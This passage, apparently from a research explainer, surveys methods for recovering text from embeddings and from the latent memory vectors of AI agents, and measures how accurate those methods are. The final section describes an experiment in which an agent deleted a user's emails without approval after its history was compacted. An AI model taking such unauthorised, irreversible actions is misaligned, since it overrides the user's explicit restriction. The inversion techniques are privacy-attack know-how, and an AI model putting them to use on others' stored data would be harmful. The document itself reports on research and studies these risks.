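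In the made-up three-number embeddings used earlier, the note about calling Mrs Dunne had the vector (2, 3, 6). Suppose the first guess is "Write to Mrs Dunne on Friday", with the vector (3, 2, 6). The similarity is 48/49, or about 0.98, and the difference is (−1, 1, 0). The corrector learned in training which changes of wording correspond to which differences. If it replaces "Write to" with "Call" and the new vector is (2, 3, 6), the similarity is 1 and the search stops.

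Morris and colleagues ran the inverter on texts they already had and embedded its guesses. They then trained the corrector to produce each original text from the guess and the vectors of both texts. This required only the encoder's outputs, not its weights, so the method also works with commercial encoders available only over the internet.

The simplest search follows a single guess, while a wider one keeps several. For example, if the program keeps eight guesses and generates eight corrections of each, it embeds 64 candidates per round and keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to e.

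### The 92% result and its reproduction

Most of vec2text's accuracy came from the search. In tests on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open encoder, its first guess was never exactly right. After 20 rounds of correction, it recovered 40% of the passages word for word, and 30 more rounds added almost nothing. With the wider search, 50 rounds recovered 92%.

Later papers often quote this figure, but it was a best case even in 2023, because the test passages had the same source and length as the training passages. With OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-ada-002, exact recovery was 61% for 32-token texts and 8% for texts of about 81 tokens. The reconstructions of the longer texts still contained many of the original words, scoring 84 out of 100 for word overlap regardless of order.

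Morris and colleagues also tested how well Vec2text recovers names, using hospital notes to which other researchers had added invented names. It recovered 89% of the full names, but only 26% of the notes exactly. That is encouraging for a successor who wants to know which customer expects a call. But the wrong names are hard to notice because they still look like names. In one note, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson".

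In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the published models and got 94% exact recovery, compared with 92% in the original study. The main result holds, but only under narrow conditions. Morris and colleagues had trained one model for OpenAI embeddings of texts up to 32 tokens and another for texts up to 128, but released only the second. On 32-token texts, the 128-token model recovered 4.8% exactly, compared with 60.9% in the original study. Both released models worked best at the length they were trained on. An agent's notes vary in length, so recovering them would probably require several inverters or one trained on a similar mix of lengths.

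The reproduction also includes the closest available test of codes such as order numbers. Seputis and colleagues embedded leaked passwords, 1,000 at each of three levels of difficulty, and tried to recover them. With the OpenAI encoder, vec2text recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. With GTR-base it recovered none, and they could not explain why. These rates may not carry over to order numbers, because each password was embedded alone, whereas an order number such as "4471" sits inside a sentence. The OpenAI results do show that an embedding can preserve a short string with little meaning.

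### Reconstruction without a trained inverter

Vec2text needs a new inverter and corrector for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, a method that avoids this by generating candidate texts with an ordinary language model and using the encoder to test them. The model starts from the prompt "tell me a story". At each position, it generates the 30 most likely next tokens for each of 30 partial texts. The encoder embeds all 900 candidates, and the program keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the stored one.

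The result usually has roughly the right subject but the wrong words, so the program searches again with a prompt for a sentence similar to the best one so far. A correction model then predicts the original text from the candidates, without the vector, so the same model works for every encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs in ten minutes on candidates for 400 documents and one encoder, and it also improved the results for three other encoders.

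This convenience comes with a loss of exactness. On 32-token web passages, word overlap was between 50 and 60 for the four encoders, far below vec2text's 99 in its best setting. One passage gave the cost of removing a 45-foot tree as around 450 dollars, and its reconstruction began "with a price tag of around $450 for a 45 - foot tree". Both figures are correct, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often reconstructions preserve figures.

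They also reconstructed emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction revealed any information about the original. Depending on the encoder, 82% to 92% of the reconstructions passed. This test suits a study of privacy, but passing it doesn't mean a reconstruction would help anyone continue a task. For example, a reconstruction could pass by mentioning a promotion without identifying who received it.

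### Commercial encoders in 2026

The most recent comparison of commercial encoders is *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* by Elaasar and Lopes (2026). They trained vec2text for GTR-base, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, then tested each trained version on 800 texts from each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of a one-line note. The program kept one guess per text and corrected it up to five times. The table gives the percentage of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces.

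| Type of text | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

These rates are far below 92% even for GTR-base, the encoder that gave the 92%, so they don't show that embeddings have become harder to invert. The search here made five corrections to a single guess, which is much weaker than 50 rounds with several guesses, and the test texts came from different sources than the training texts.

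The 47.4% for health instructions is probably partly due to repeated phrasing. Many health questions start the same way, for example with "What are the symptoms of", and a model can guess such openings without much help from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the inverter without the embedding, so they can't say how much it would have guessed. They also trained each model only once and give no margins of error, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

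Code was recovered exactly less often than any other category, and failed attempts at code were also further from the original than failed attempts at prose. Elaasar and Lopes scored similarity in meaning from 0 to 100 with a measure that compares words in context. Every encoder scored above 87 on every category of prose, but only between 47 and 68 on code. In one illustrative pair, a two-argument function that returns a + b came back with its arguments renamed and the word "return" repeated, so it would not run. An agent's memory often contains commands, file paths and database queries, where one wrong character can matter more than a wrong word in a sentence.

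For a successor, the largest omission is that Elaasar and Lopes did not separately measure how well names, numbers and other specific details were recovered. In the 75.5% of general instructions that text-embedding-3-small's inverter did not recover exactly, the error could be a missing "the" or a different customer. The similarity score can't distinguish these cases. In another of the illustrative pairs, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults became one about the disease's symptoms and treatment.

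### Longer texts

Agents often store passages much longer than one line. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurements of how recovery falls with length, but it decodes a language model's hidden state at the last token of a text. Because the model learned to use that state to predict the next word rather than to search, the results show a pattern but aren't recovery rates for a vector database.

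Rep2Text uses a small network, the adapter, to convert the single hidden state into several vectors that a second language model can process like words to generate the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from about 60 for 8-token passages to 48 for 16 tokens and about 36 for 64. In a separate test with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 46 at 16 tokens to 30 at both 128 and 256. Some of the overlap at those lengths must come from common words that any two passages on the same subject share.

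As passages got longer, the reconstructions kept the topic better than the wording. An AI judge scored how well they preserved the original topic, and the average was at least 68 out of 100 even for the 128- and 256-token passages. As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on hidden states paired with unrelated texts, and performance collapsed. The second model was therefore getting information from the hidden state and not just writing typical Wikipedia sentences.

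Vec2text shows a similar decline with length, but ZSinvert's word overlap stayed near 50 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens. This may be because ZSinvert recovers the gist but few exact details, regardless of length.

Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, decode embeddings of clinical-trial abstracts to help readers get the gist. They connected an encoder to a language model and trained the model on about 190,000 abstracts to carry out five tasks from the vectors alone: rewrite the abstract, write one of its sections, summarize it in plain language, list what two trials have in common, and list how they differ. The abstracts averaged 304 tokens, more than twice the 128 for which Morris and colleagues had trained vec2text.

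Ondov and colleagues scored each rewritten abstract by embedding it and comparing its vector with the original's. The best version of ctELM reached a similarity of 0.87. The published vec2text model reached 0.70, or 0.82 when it worked on a separate embedding of each section. A score like this shows that the rewritten abstract is about the same kind of trial, but not that the number of patients or the dose is right.

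An employee with thousands of orphaned vectors could use such a tool to sort them, for example by asking which notes are about promises and which are about damaged goods. But the tool would write fluent text for any vector. Ondov and colleagues also gave ctELM vectors made by blending or shifting real ones, and it produced plausible abstracts of trials that never took place. Fluent output therefore isn't evidence that a vector came from a real note, and the problem is worse with vectors that never encoded a text.

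### Indexes of page images

Recovery can be much better when a system stores many vectors for one document. Some search systems treat each page as a picture, divide it into small squares, and keep one vector per square. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from these vectors, and tested it on 2,000 pages from eight professional fields. If the refund agent had indexed scanned invoices this way, the employee would face a similar problem in reconstructing them.

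The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of what Liu and colleagues call sensitive tokens, meaning numbers, capitalized words and acronyms. Picking the most similar page from the training collection recovered 23% of the words and 15% of the sensitive tokens, because documents of the same kind share vocabulary. Without any vectors, the generator recovered almost nothing.

The amount of stored data helps explain the result. A page had an average of 1,241 vectors of 320 numbers each, or about 400,000 numbers, while a typical text embedding has 768 or 1,536. Position also matters, as it does for the algorithm SIPIT, which needs a saved state for every token. Each vector describes a known part of the page, so the generator can place its content roughly where it belongs. When Liu and colleagues merged vectors from different parts of the page, which saves storage space, the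 share of words recovered fell to about 8%. The results also depended heavily on the encoder. With a second encoder, the redrawn pages contained 8% of the words, fewer than the most similar training page did.

Even a very good reconstruction can mislead. Liu and colleagues show part of a statistical table in which 59 of 60 numbers came back correctly, but 58 became −53, in the same typeface as the others. They chose this page as an example, so 59 out of 60 isn't a typical rate. They say they have no way to verify which parts of a redrawn page are correct.

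### Why a wrong order number is worse than a gap

When the vector doesn't determine a word, the model reconstructing the text still fills in a likely one. This does little harm for ordinary words, but names and numbers have many equally likely alternatives, so a guess is often wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a passage about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards. Rep2Text's reconstruction has 14 films and the 80th awards, and the one from vec2text, which they adapted to the same task, has eight films and the 59th. In another example, vec2text changed the actor Phil LaMarr's name to "David A. Smith" and gave a different date of birth.

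Suppose the refund agent's note reads "Claim on order 4471 still open" and the reconstruction reads "Claim on order 4417 still open". If order 4417 exists, the employee may refund the wrong customer and leave the real claim unresolved. A reconstruction that read "Claim on order [unclear] still open" would contain less information but lead to a better decision, because the employee would know to search the sales records for open claims.

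One way to produce such gaps is to reconstruct the text several times and keep only what the versions share. Liu and colleagues left this method to future work, but they found some support for it. Two pages redrawn from the same vectors agreed with each other no more than each agreed with the original, which suggests that most of what they shared came from the source. The method would miss any error that the model makes every time, as it might if the vector itself points to the wrong digit.

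### Checking a reconstruction by embedding it again

A stronger check, which works for any guess, is to embed the reconstructed text and compare the result with the stored vector. Morris and colleagues treat an exact match as proof, because different texts so rarely share a vector. The comparison has to use the same encoder version and settings, and allow for rounding.

A near match between embeddings is much weaker evidence that the text was recovered. With the OpenAI encoder and 81-token texts, vec2text's reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals, yet only 8% were exact. The similarity can even fall as the reconstruction improves. For GTR-base, ZSinvert's correction step raised word overlap from 32 to 54 but lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.87. The most extreme case is in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which ran ZSinvert on embeddings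 with random noise added. For one encoder, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals but a word overlap of only 12.

A program that searches for a close vector will find one, whether or not the words are right. So a high similarity is better evidence for a sentence that the employee wrote independently than for one that the search chose for its similarity.

The successor could check a doubtful four-digit number by testing every possibility. A program can insert each of the 10,000 numbers into the reconstructed sentence, embed all the versions, and look for an exact match with the stored embedding. This works only if every other word in the sentence is right. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote, 0.01 cents per 1,000 tokens, the search would cost about three cents for a 32-token note. None of these experiments included such a search. The successor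 could also shorten the list by testing only the order numbers in the sales records.

### What the successor needs

Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compare the requirements of the main inversion methods. Every method they list needs either access to the encoder or a set of texts with their vectors. The employee therefore first needs to find out which encoder the agent used and whether it still runs. The length of the vectors narrows the choice but may not settle it, since text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small both produce 1,536 numbers. One surviving note with both its text and its vector would be enough to test the candidates, because the right encoder turns the text into that vector.

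If the encoder is no longer available, surviving notes can partly replace it. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, first train a decoder for an encoder they control, using 150,000 public sentences. They then take known pairs from the other encoder and find the matrix W that best satisfies

E_old × W ≈ E_new.

Each row of E_old is the old encoder's vector for a known text, and the matching row of E_new is the new encoder's vector for the same text. Ordinary least squares gives W in one step. Multiplying an orphaned vector by W moves it into the new encoder's space, where the decoder can turn it into text.

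With 1,000 pairs of texts and their embeddings, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 out of 100 on a measure of words recovered in the right order, including 41 for two OpenAI encoders. Random vectors scored 7. The decoder was the main limit, since it reached only 54 on vectors from its own encoder. With a single pair, ALGEN scored about 10, which Chen and colleagues count as a partial success, though it is barely above the score for random vectors. An attacker has to steal these pairs, but a company may already have thousands from notes whose text is intact.

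A successor who has neither the encoder nor any pairs of texts and vectors can expect to recover little more than the texts' subjects. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one by matching the overall shape of two large collections of vectors. It relies on different encoders arranging texts in similar ways. In the main experiments, they trained it on vectors from a million passages for each encoder.

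On text like the translator's training data, a translated vector was usually closer to the right text's vector than to any of about 8,000 others. On medical records, this was true for between 1% and 100% of vectors, depending on the two encoders. Jha and colleagues used the translated vectors to identify topics, diseases and some of the contents of emails. That could help an employee sort the agent's notes, but it wouldn't reveal Mrs Dunne's name.

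| Method | What must have survived | Preparation | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | The encoder | Millions of public texts and 30 to 60 hours on five processors | Exact text for some short notes |
| ZSinvert | The encoder | Ten minutes of training, reusable for any encoder | The gist, with about half the words |
| ALGEN | About 1,000 notes with both text and vector | A decoder trained on 150,000 public sentences | Part of the wording |
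| vec2vec | A large collection of vectors | Training on about a million vectors per encoder | Topics and some details |

Computing time also affects the choice of method. For text-embedding-3-small, Elaasar and Lopes trained the inverter for 13 hours and the corrector for 48 on five high-end graphics processors, and needed 192 gigabytes of disk space for the first guesses alone. After training, reconstructing each note took about four seconds on one processor. ZSinvert took 90 seconds per passage but could start almost immediately.

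Reconstructing 10,000 notes would take about three days with vec2text, including training, and more than ten days with ZSinvert on one processor. An employee who has to take over the same morning could reconstruct about 160 notes with ZSinvert in four hours. It would make sense to choose those notes by date or by search, for example the ones closest to the question "What have we promised customers?"

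### How privacy protection gets in the way

Some owners add a small random number to every coordinate of a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by only 2%, while the phrase overlap between the reconstructions and the original text fell to 13% of its former level. The noise makes the text much harder to recover for an authorized successor as well as for a thief.

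Wang and colleagues explain that vec2text does so badly here because both the stored vector and the guess's vector are noisy. In the setting they study, the encoder adds fresh noise to every vector it returns. For vectors of 768 numbers, the noise in one vector has a length of about 0.28, and the noise in the difference between two has a length of about 0.39. For comparison, many encoders produce vectors of length 1. As the guess improves, the real difference between the vectors shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector ends up responding mostly to noise.

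One solution is to train a separate model, using only noisy vectors, to remove the noise before vec2text starts. With GTR-base, this raised word overlap from 58 to 77, compared with 87 when there was no noise. So noise at this level mostly delays a determined reader, who must first train the extra model.

Reconstructing the text is easier for a successor who can run the encoder without noise, because only the stored vector is noisy. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues, who assumed a noise-free encoder, found that ZSinvert's word overlap stayed around 50 to 60 at the same noise level, while Wang and colleagues measured 12 to 15.

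Noise also means that re-embedding a reconstructed text can't confirm it with an exact match, even if the text is correct. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the average similarity between a text's noisy and clean vectors was 0.92 for one encoder and 0.97 for another.

An employee with a short list of candidate texts could still pick out the right one. The noise vector is long because it adds up over 768 coordinates, but along any single direction the noise is typically only about 0.01. Suppose two versions of a note have clean vectors 0.1 apart (a similarity of 0.995). For the wrong version to be closer, the noise would have to push the stored vector more than 0.05 towards it, five times the typical amount, which would happen about once in 3.5 million cases. If the vectors were only 0.02 apart, the wrong version would be closer about one time in six. The employee could tell order 4471 from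 order 4417 this way only if the encoder puts them far enough apart, and embeddings often capture such differences poorly.

Compressing embeddings to save storage can unintentionally have a similar effect. Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits per number. Search quality hardly changed, but on one collection vec2text's phrase-overlap score fell from 59 to 19 out of 100. Rounding is easier to deal with than noise because it gives the same result every time, so the successor can round a candidate text's vector in the same way and again look for an exact match.

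*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes another protection, which multiplies all the vectors by a secret factor that only the user knows. An authorized successor who has that factor can divide by it to recover the original vectors. Random noise can't be reversed this directly unless someone kept a copy of it.

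## Experiments that try to read memory stored as learned vectors

The reconstruction experiments all started from a text, so researchers could compare each result with the original. They often can't do this with latent memory, because a single vector may blend many past tasks and designers usually train it to improve the agent's answers, not to preserve wording. A refund agent with this kind of memory might apply the manager's 200-dollar rule correctly even though the employee who inherited its files could not find out what the rule was.

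### How memory vectors enter a model

A language model first looks up each token in a table of input vectors and from then on computes only with vectors. A program can therefore insert extra vectors that match no word in the table. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticMem*, write the combined input as

X = [E(x₁), …, E(x_T), z₁, …, z_B]

Here E(x₁) to E(x_T) are the vectors of ordinary tokens, and z₁ to z_B are memory vectors, which researchers also call latent tokens. Each memory vector takes up one place in the context window, as an ordinary token does.

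ElasticMem uses a language model's hidden states as memory vectors. The model reads every stored passage once, in advance, and the program keeps the hidden states from the end of each passage. When the agent needs a memory, a small network sets the number of latent tokens for each retrieved passage, possibly zero, so that useful passages get more room.

Other systems train a module to generate the vectors. *MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) stores one embedding per document chunk, much as a vector database does. For each new question, its module reads all the embeddings and produces 16 latent tokens. Other methods compress existing states. Kuratov and colleagues cite one that shrinks a key-value cache up to a hundredfold with negligible loss in question answering.

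For a successor, what the program keeps on disk matters more than what enters the model. ElasticMem's memory bank includes the text of each passage next to its vectors, so an employee could read it. Memorilla's permanent store holds only embeddings, and its 16 latent tokens exist only for the current question. An employee with that store and no source documents would have to try embedding inversion to recover the text.

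### Less text to process, more detail kept

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey this field and argue for it in *The Latent Space*. They argue that most of the words in a long piece of written reasoning serve grammar and coherence and carry little content. Writing also forces the model to reduce a rich internal state to a single word at every step, which loses detail and takes time. They say vectors avoid these problems, but accept that people can't read vectors directly, because a single number in a vector has no straightforward meaning.

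Recent results support the claim about efficiency. Liu and colleagues built Coca-Cola, a system that compresses the result of each tool call into 128 latent tokens, and tested it on agents that answer questions by searching the web. Across two pairs of models and four sets of questions, it cut total token use by 70% to 89% and running time by 24% to 56%. In one case the average input fell from 31,693 tokens to 3,003. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations, probably because the full search results contained a lot of distracting material.

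With a 7-billion-parameter model, ElasticMem answered questions about long histories 24.6% more accurately, in relative terms, than the best competing memory system. Its success rate in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores, was 27.2% higher.

The evidence on how well Memorilla preserves detail is mixed. On FactKG, a test of whether claims match a collection of facts, it reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the same model reading all the documents, and it used 108 times fewer tokens for the documents. Fallahpour and colleagues also used questions about stories to compare Memorilla with a system that retrieves up to 50 chunks of text. Memorilla did better on "why" and "how" questions but worse on "who" and "which" questions. They conclude that Memorilla can lose fine-grained facts, perhaps because its encoder wasn't trained to preserve them. The refund agent's successor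 needs that kind of fact, such as which customer expects a call.

### 1,568 tokens in one vector

A single vector can store a lot of text exactly if someone optimizes it to do so. Kuratov and colleagues measured how close real models come to the limit set by their capacity formula, described earlier. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector at the start of its input, and changed the vector's numbers step by step until the model predicted each next token of a chosen text. They optimized a separate vector for each text.

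Given a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from published books. The limit was the same for fan fiction that appeared online after the model's release, so the result didn't depend on the model having memorized the books. For random words, which have no grammar or plot to help the model, the limit was 792 tokens. A much smaller model reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

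Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as recovered if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly. A 1,568-token text could therefore contain up to 15 errors, any of which could be in an order number. They also gave the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions.

The number of tokens recovered depended on the model as well as on the vector. With models of about a billion parameters, it ranged from 128 to 512, even though several of these models use vectors of the same length.

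This experiment measures a vector's capacity rather than what an agent's memory normally holds. The optimization used the full text throughout and needed far more computing than an encoder, which reads a text once. According to Kuratov and colleagues, practical encoders compress text without loss by a factor of about ten at most, compared with more than 1,500 here. Ordinary memory systems don't search for the best possible vector for every note, and the employee can't run that search afterwards because it requires the missing text.

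Successful decoding does not explain the vectors either. Kuratov and colleagues could recover the words because they had trained each vector to make one particular model produce them, but they say the nature of these representations remains largely unclear.

### What MemGen's memory looks like as words

In *MemGen*, Zhang, Fu and Yan (2025) built a generated memory and tried to find out what its vectors did.

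1. A language model with fixed weights, the reasoner, works on the task and writes its output token by token.
2. Whenever it writes a comma, a period or a similar mark, a small network called the trigger computes from its hidden states how likely it is that a memory would help.
3. If the trigger calls for one, another small network, the weaver, turns the same hidden states into two, four or eight new vectors.
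4. The program puts these vectors in front of the reasoner's hidden states, and the reasoner continues.

With this system, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 19% to 64%, compared with 55% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the lessons from past tasks are stored in the weaver's weights, and the weaver produces vectors only for the moment at hand. Someone who could read every vector the agent had used would see only the parts of its experience that the weaver had drawn on so far.

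Zhang and colleagues tried to read the memories by forced decoding, which turns each vector into a token from the model's vocabulary even though none really matches it. The results were unreadable. In trivia questions, the memory before a search for a Lloyd Webber musical decoded to a string containing "UPPORT", "eniable" and "certif". The same string appeared before a search for a 1970s hit song and before the answer to that question. In programming tasks, ".keyword_pick" came before many different lines of code. In arithmetic problems, the first memory was mostly the word "even", repeated.

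These strings don't identify the subject of the question, but the vectors they were decoded from might. A token from a vocabulary of this size carries about 17 bits, so forced decoding discards almost all the other information in a vector of thousands of numbers. Two different memories can therefore produce the same string.

### What happened when researchers removed groups of memories

Before decoding the vectors, Zhang and colleagues averaged those of each memory into one and grouped the averages with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, placing each point in the group whose center is nearest. Memories from different kinds of tasks lay in separate regions, with related tasks, such as two sets of programming problems, close together. Memories from a single set of tasks also formed groups, and those in the same group often had similar endings when decoded.

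To find out what the groups did, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time while the agent answered trivia questions. The program compared each new memory's average vector with every token in the vocabulary and the center of every group. If the center of the group being removed was among the ten closest matches, the program discarded the whole memory. People then read the agent's failed attempts and assigned each to one of eight types.

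Removing group 2 made the agent fail substantially more often at planning and at combining several pieces of information. Without group 3, it more often made malformed tool calls, misused tool results and gave answers in the wrong format. Without group 1, it more often misunderstood the task or acted against its own stated reasoning, and its planning also got worse. Zhang and colleagues named these functions planning memory, procedural memory and working memory, respectively, and also assigned group 4 to working memory.

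Removing a group of memories gives better evidence than decoding them into strings because it tests what the memories do. If failures of one kind increase when a group is missing, the group probably helped to prevent them. But the groups were named after the results were known, and the test covered only one set of questions. A memory close to two group centers would be removed in both tests, which makes the groups' effects harder to separate. Removing the same number of memories at random would show how much of the change came from losing memories in general. The paper also reports four groups but labels them 0 to 4, which would make five.

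Even if the names are right, they describe what the vectors do, not the information stored in them. An employee might learn that one group of vectors helps the refund agent format its replies and another helps it plan, which could be useful to an engineer repairing the agent. The employee would not learn that the limit is 200 dollars or that Mrs Dunne expects a call on Friday.

### Vectors trained to turn back into text

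In *NextMem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) require from the start that the stored vectors can be turned back into the original text. The encoder and decoder are both built on the language model Qwen3-8B. The encoder reads a passage and produces 15 vectors, one after another, and the decoder has to write out the passage from those vectors alone.

In training, the decoder first learns to repeat a text it is shown, after which its weights stay fixed. Next, one vector replaces the first 16 tokens of the text, and the encoder learns to produce a vector from which the decoder can restore them. Then two vectors replace the first 32 tokens, and so on until 15 vectors replace 240 tokens. Without these gradual steps, the reconstructions were considerably worse.

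The finished system rebuilt passages far more accurately than the other methods tested. Word overlap with the original ranged from 86 out of 100 for passages from English exams to 98 for short factual passages from Wikipedia. Overlap was 96 on LoCoMo and 94 on LongMemEval, two collections of conversations made to test long-term memory. Storing each number in the vectors with 4 bits made almost no difference.

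Zhang and colleagues also tried turning NextMem's vectors directly into single tokens, much like MemGen's forced decoding. They got isolated words from the original passage in no coherent order, although the full decoder could rebuild most of the text. So unreadable output from forced decoding is weak evidence that the information is missing.

To find where the vectors store information, they also took an eight-sentence paragraph, replaced the names and other specifics one sentence at a time, and measured which vectors changed. Earlier sentences mainly affected earlier vectors, and later sentences affected later ones. This comes closer to reading the memory than MemGen's groups do, because it connects a particular vector to a particular statement, though the test used only one paragraph.

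NextMem makes more errors as a passage approaches or exceeds the 240-token length it trained on. Zhang and colleagues show this with descriptions of a fictional woman named Alice. NextMem reconstructed a 91-word description almost perfectly. When it reconstructed a 190-word description, Los Angeles became San Francisco, her electric violin became an electric bass, and her cat became a bunny. A 263-word description ended by saying that she was severely allergic to peanuts, but the reconstruction ended with "She has no dietary restrictions."

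Zhang and colleagues describe the longest reconstruction as preserving the essential persona, and most of it does fit the same person. But it is wrong about Alice's food in a way that would make it worse than no record for someone preparing her lunch. As with inverted embeddings, the text reads smoothly even where it is wrong. This problem is easy to fix here, because a program can split long notes before encoding them.

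### The cost of being able to read the vectors

Even if the decoder can turn vectors back into text, the agent may not be able to use them well. Zhang and colleagues compared answering questions directly from NextMem's vectors, from the text rebuilt from those vectors, and from the original text. They also tested an older method, ICAE, which uses 128 vectors instead of 15. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge accepted.

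| Question set | NextMem's vectors | Text rebuilt from them | ICAE's vectors | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 80.7 | 85.7 | 93.5 |
| SQuAD | 32.2 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 93.4 |
| LoCoMo | 28.7 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 69.9 |
| LongMemEval | 19.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 69.7 |

With NextMem, the agent has to convert its memory back into text to use it well, which loses the token savings that were the main reason for using vectors. The agent also did clearly better with the original text than with the rebuilt text, even on LoCoMo, where word overlap between the two was 96 out of 100. The few wrong words may have been the ones the questions asked about, although the reconstruction test used passages that were prepared differently.

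Zhang and colleagues see a trade-off between reconstructing text accurately and following instructions. ICAE's results fit that account, since it reconstructed texts less accurately but worked better when the model used its vectors directly. But ICAE also has more than eight times as many vectors and had an extra round of training on language tasks, so the comparison can't show that accurate reconstruction itself makes the vectors less useful for following instructions.

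Liu and colleagues provide a cleaner test. They trained one version of Coca-Cola's compressor to rebuild the tool results and another to preserve the agent's next action. The second version learned by reducing a loss that, in simplified notation, is

loss = a × D(p_full, p_latent) + b × CE(recorded action, p_latent)

Here p_full gives the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions when it sees the full tool result, and p_latent gives them when it sees only the vectors. D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. CE is larger when the agent gives a low probability to the action it took in the recorded run. The weights a and b set how much each part counts.

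The version trained on actions gave more accurate answers than the version trained on reconstruction in seven of the eight combinations of models and question sets, and it saved more tokens in all eight. On one set with smaller gains, its word-overlap score was 34, compared with 31. On another, it was 59, compared with 41. A company that chose between them by the agent's performance would usually pick the version trained on actions, which is not required to preserve the text.

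That version can discard anything that doesn't affect the next step. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a page about a motor race and needs only the name of a driver, Sébastien Buemi, to search for his year of birth. Similarly, if the refund agent looks up an order and its next step is to ask for a photograph, the vectors need to contain only enough information to lead to that request. They might not include the delivery address when the employee later wants it.

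NextMem's vectors don't save storage space either. Qwen3-8B uses 4,096 numbers per vector, so 15 vectors at 16 bits per number take about 983,000 bits, while 240 tokens of text take about 4,100. Even at 4 bits per number, the vectors are about 60 times as large as the text. A company could keep the text alongside the vectors with almost no extra storage space.

### Descriptions and direct questions

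Another approach is to train a model to describe a different model's vectors in ordinary language. Rep2Text and ctELM, from the previous section, do a version of this. Their tests used encyclopedia passages and clinical-trial abstracts, not an agent's stored memory, and compared the output with the original texts.

A description of MemGen's vectors would need a different check because there is no single original to compare it with. Researchers could change the agent's training experience and see whether the description changes. If the manager's limit had been 300 dollars during training, an accurate description of the relevant memory should give 300 instead of 200. A description that stayed the same would probably reflect what the describing model had learned about typical refund policies.

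The employee can also skip the description and ask the agent's own model a question with the memory in place, such as "Above what amount does a refund need approval?" On LongMemEval, the model answered about half of the questions correctly from ICAE's vectors and a fifth from NextMem's (see the table above). The employee would have to know what to ask and would have no passage to check the answers against.

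Asking the same question with the memory removed helps separate recall from guessing. On a test of whether an assistant remembers what users have revealed about themselves, Memorilla scored 44.6%, compared with 25.6% for the same model without documents. The memory supplied information that the model did not have, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. If the refund agent gives a limit of 200 dollars only when its memory is present, the figure probably came from the memory, but it could still be a distorted version of what the manager wrote.

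### Searching with vectors and answering from text

*Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentGraphMem, a system that keeps part of its memory readable so that people can see which evidence it used. A language model reads a long document in sections and extracts short statements, each with two items and the relation between them. For the refund agent, one statement might be "refunds above 200 dollars | need approval from | the manager". The system computes a vector for each statement, uses the vectors to find the statements most relevant to a question, and gives the answering model only the text of those statements.

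With an 8-billion-parameter model, LatentGraphMem averaged 63.3% accuracy on three sets of questions about long documents. The same model averaged 54.7% when it read the documents directly and 54.6% with MemGen. However, at all three model sizes Zhang and colleagues tested, MemGen's answers shared more words with the reference answers on average than LatentGraphMem's did.

An employee could read the statements behind any answer and notice if the limit was wrong. But the system can hold only a fixed number of statements and can return only what the language model extracted. If the manager's message also made an exception for damaged goods and the model left it out, neither the vectors nor the readable statements would contain it.

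## Experiments on what agents' summaries of their own work leave out

An employee can read the refund agent's last plain-English summary in a minute or two without decoding anything, but it will look complete even if the model that wrote it left out the manager's 200-dollar rule. Several experiments from 2026 measure how often summaries omit such rules. On the whole, summaries preserve what an agent needs to continue its task much better than they preserve the limits on how to do it.

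### An agent that deleted emails without approval

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked it to go through all of them and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool, and only this instruction restricted its use. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens and the program compacted the history at 100,000, so the agent had to finish the job from a summary. From then on, a scripted user sent only messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorized a deletion.

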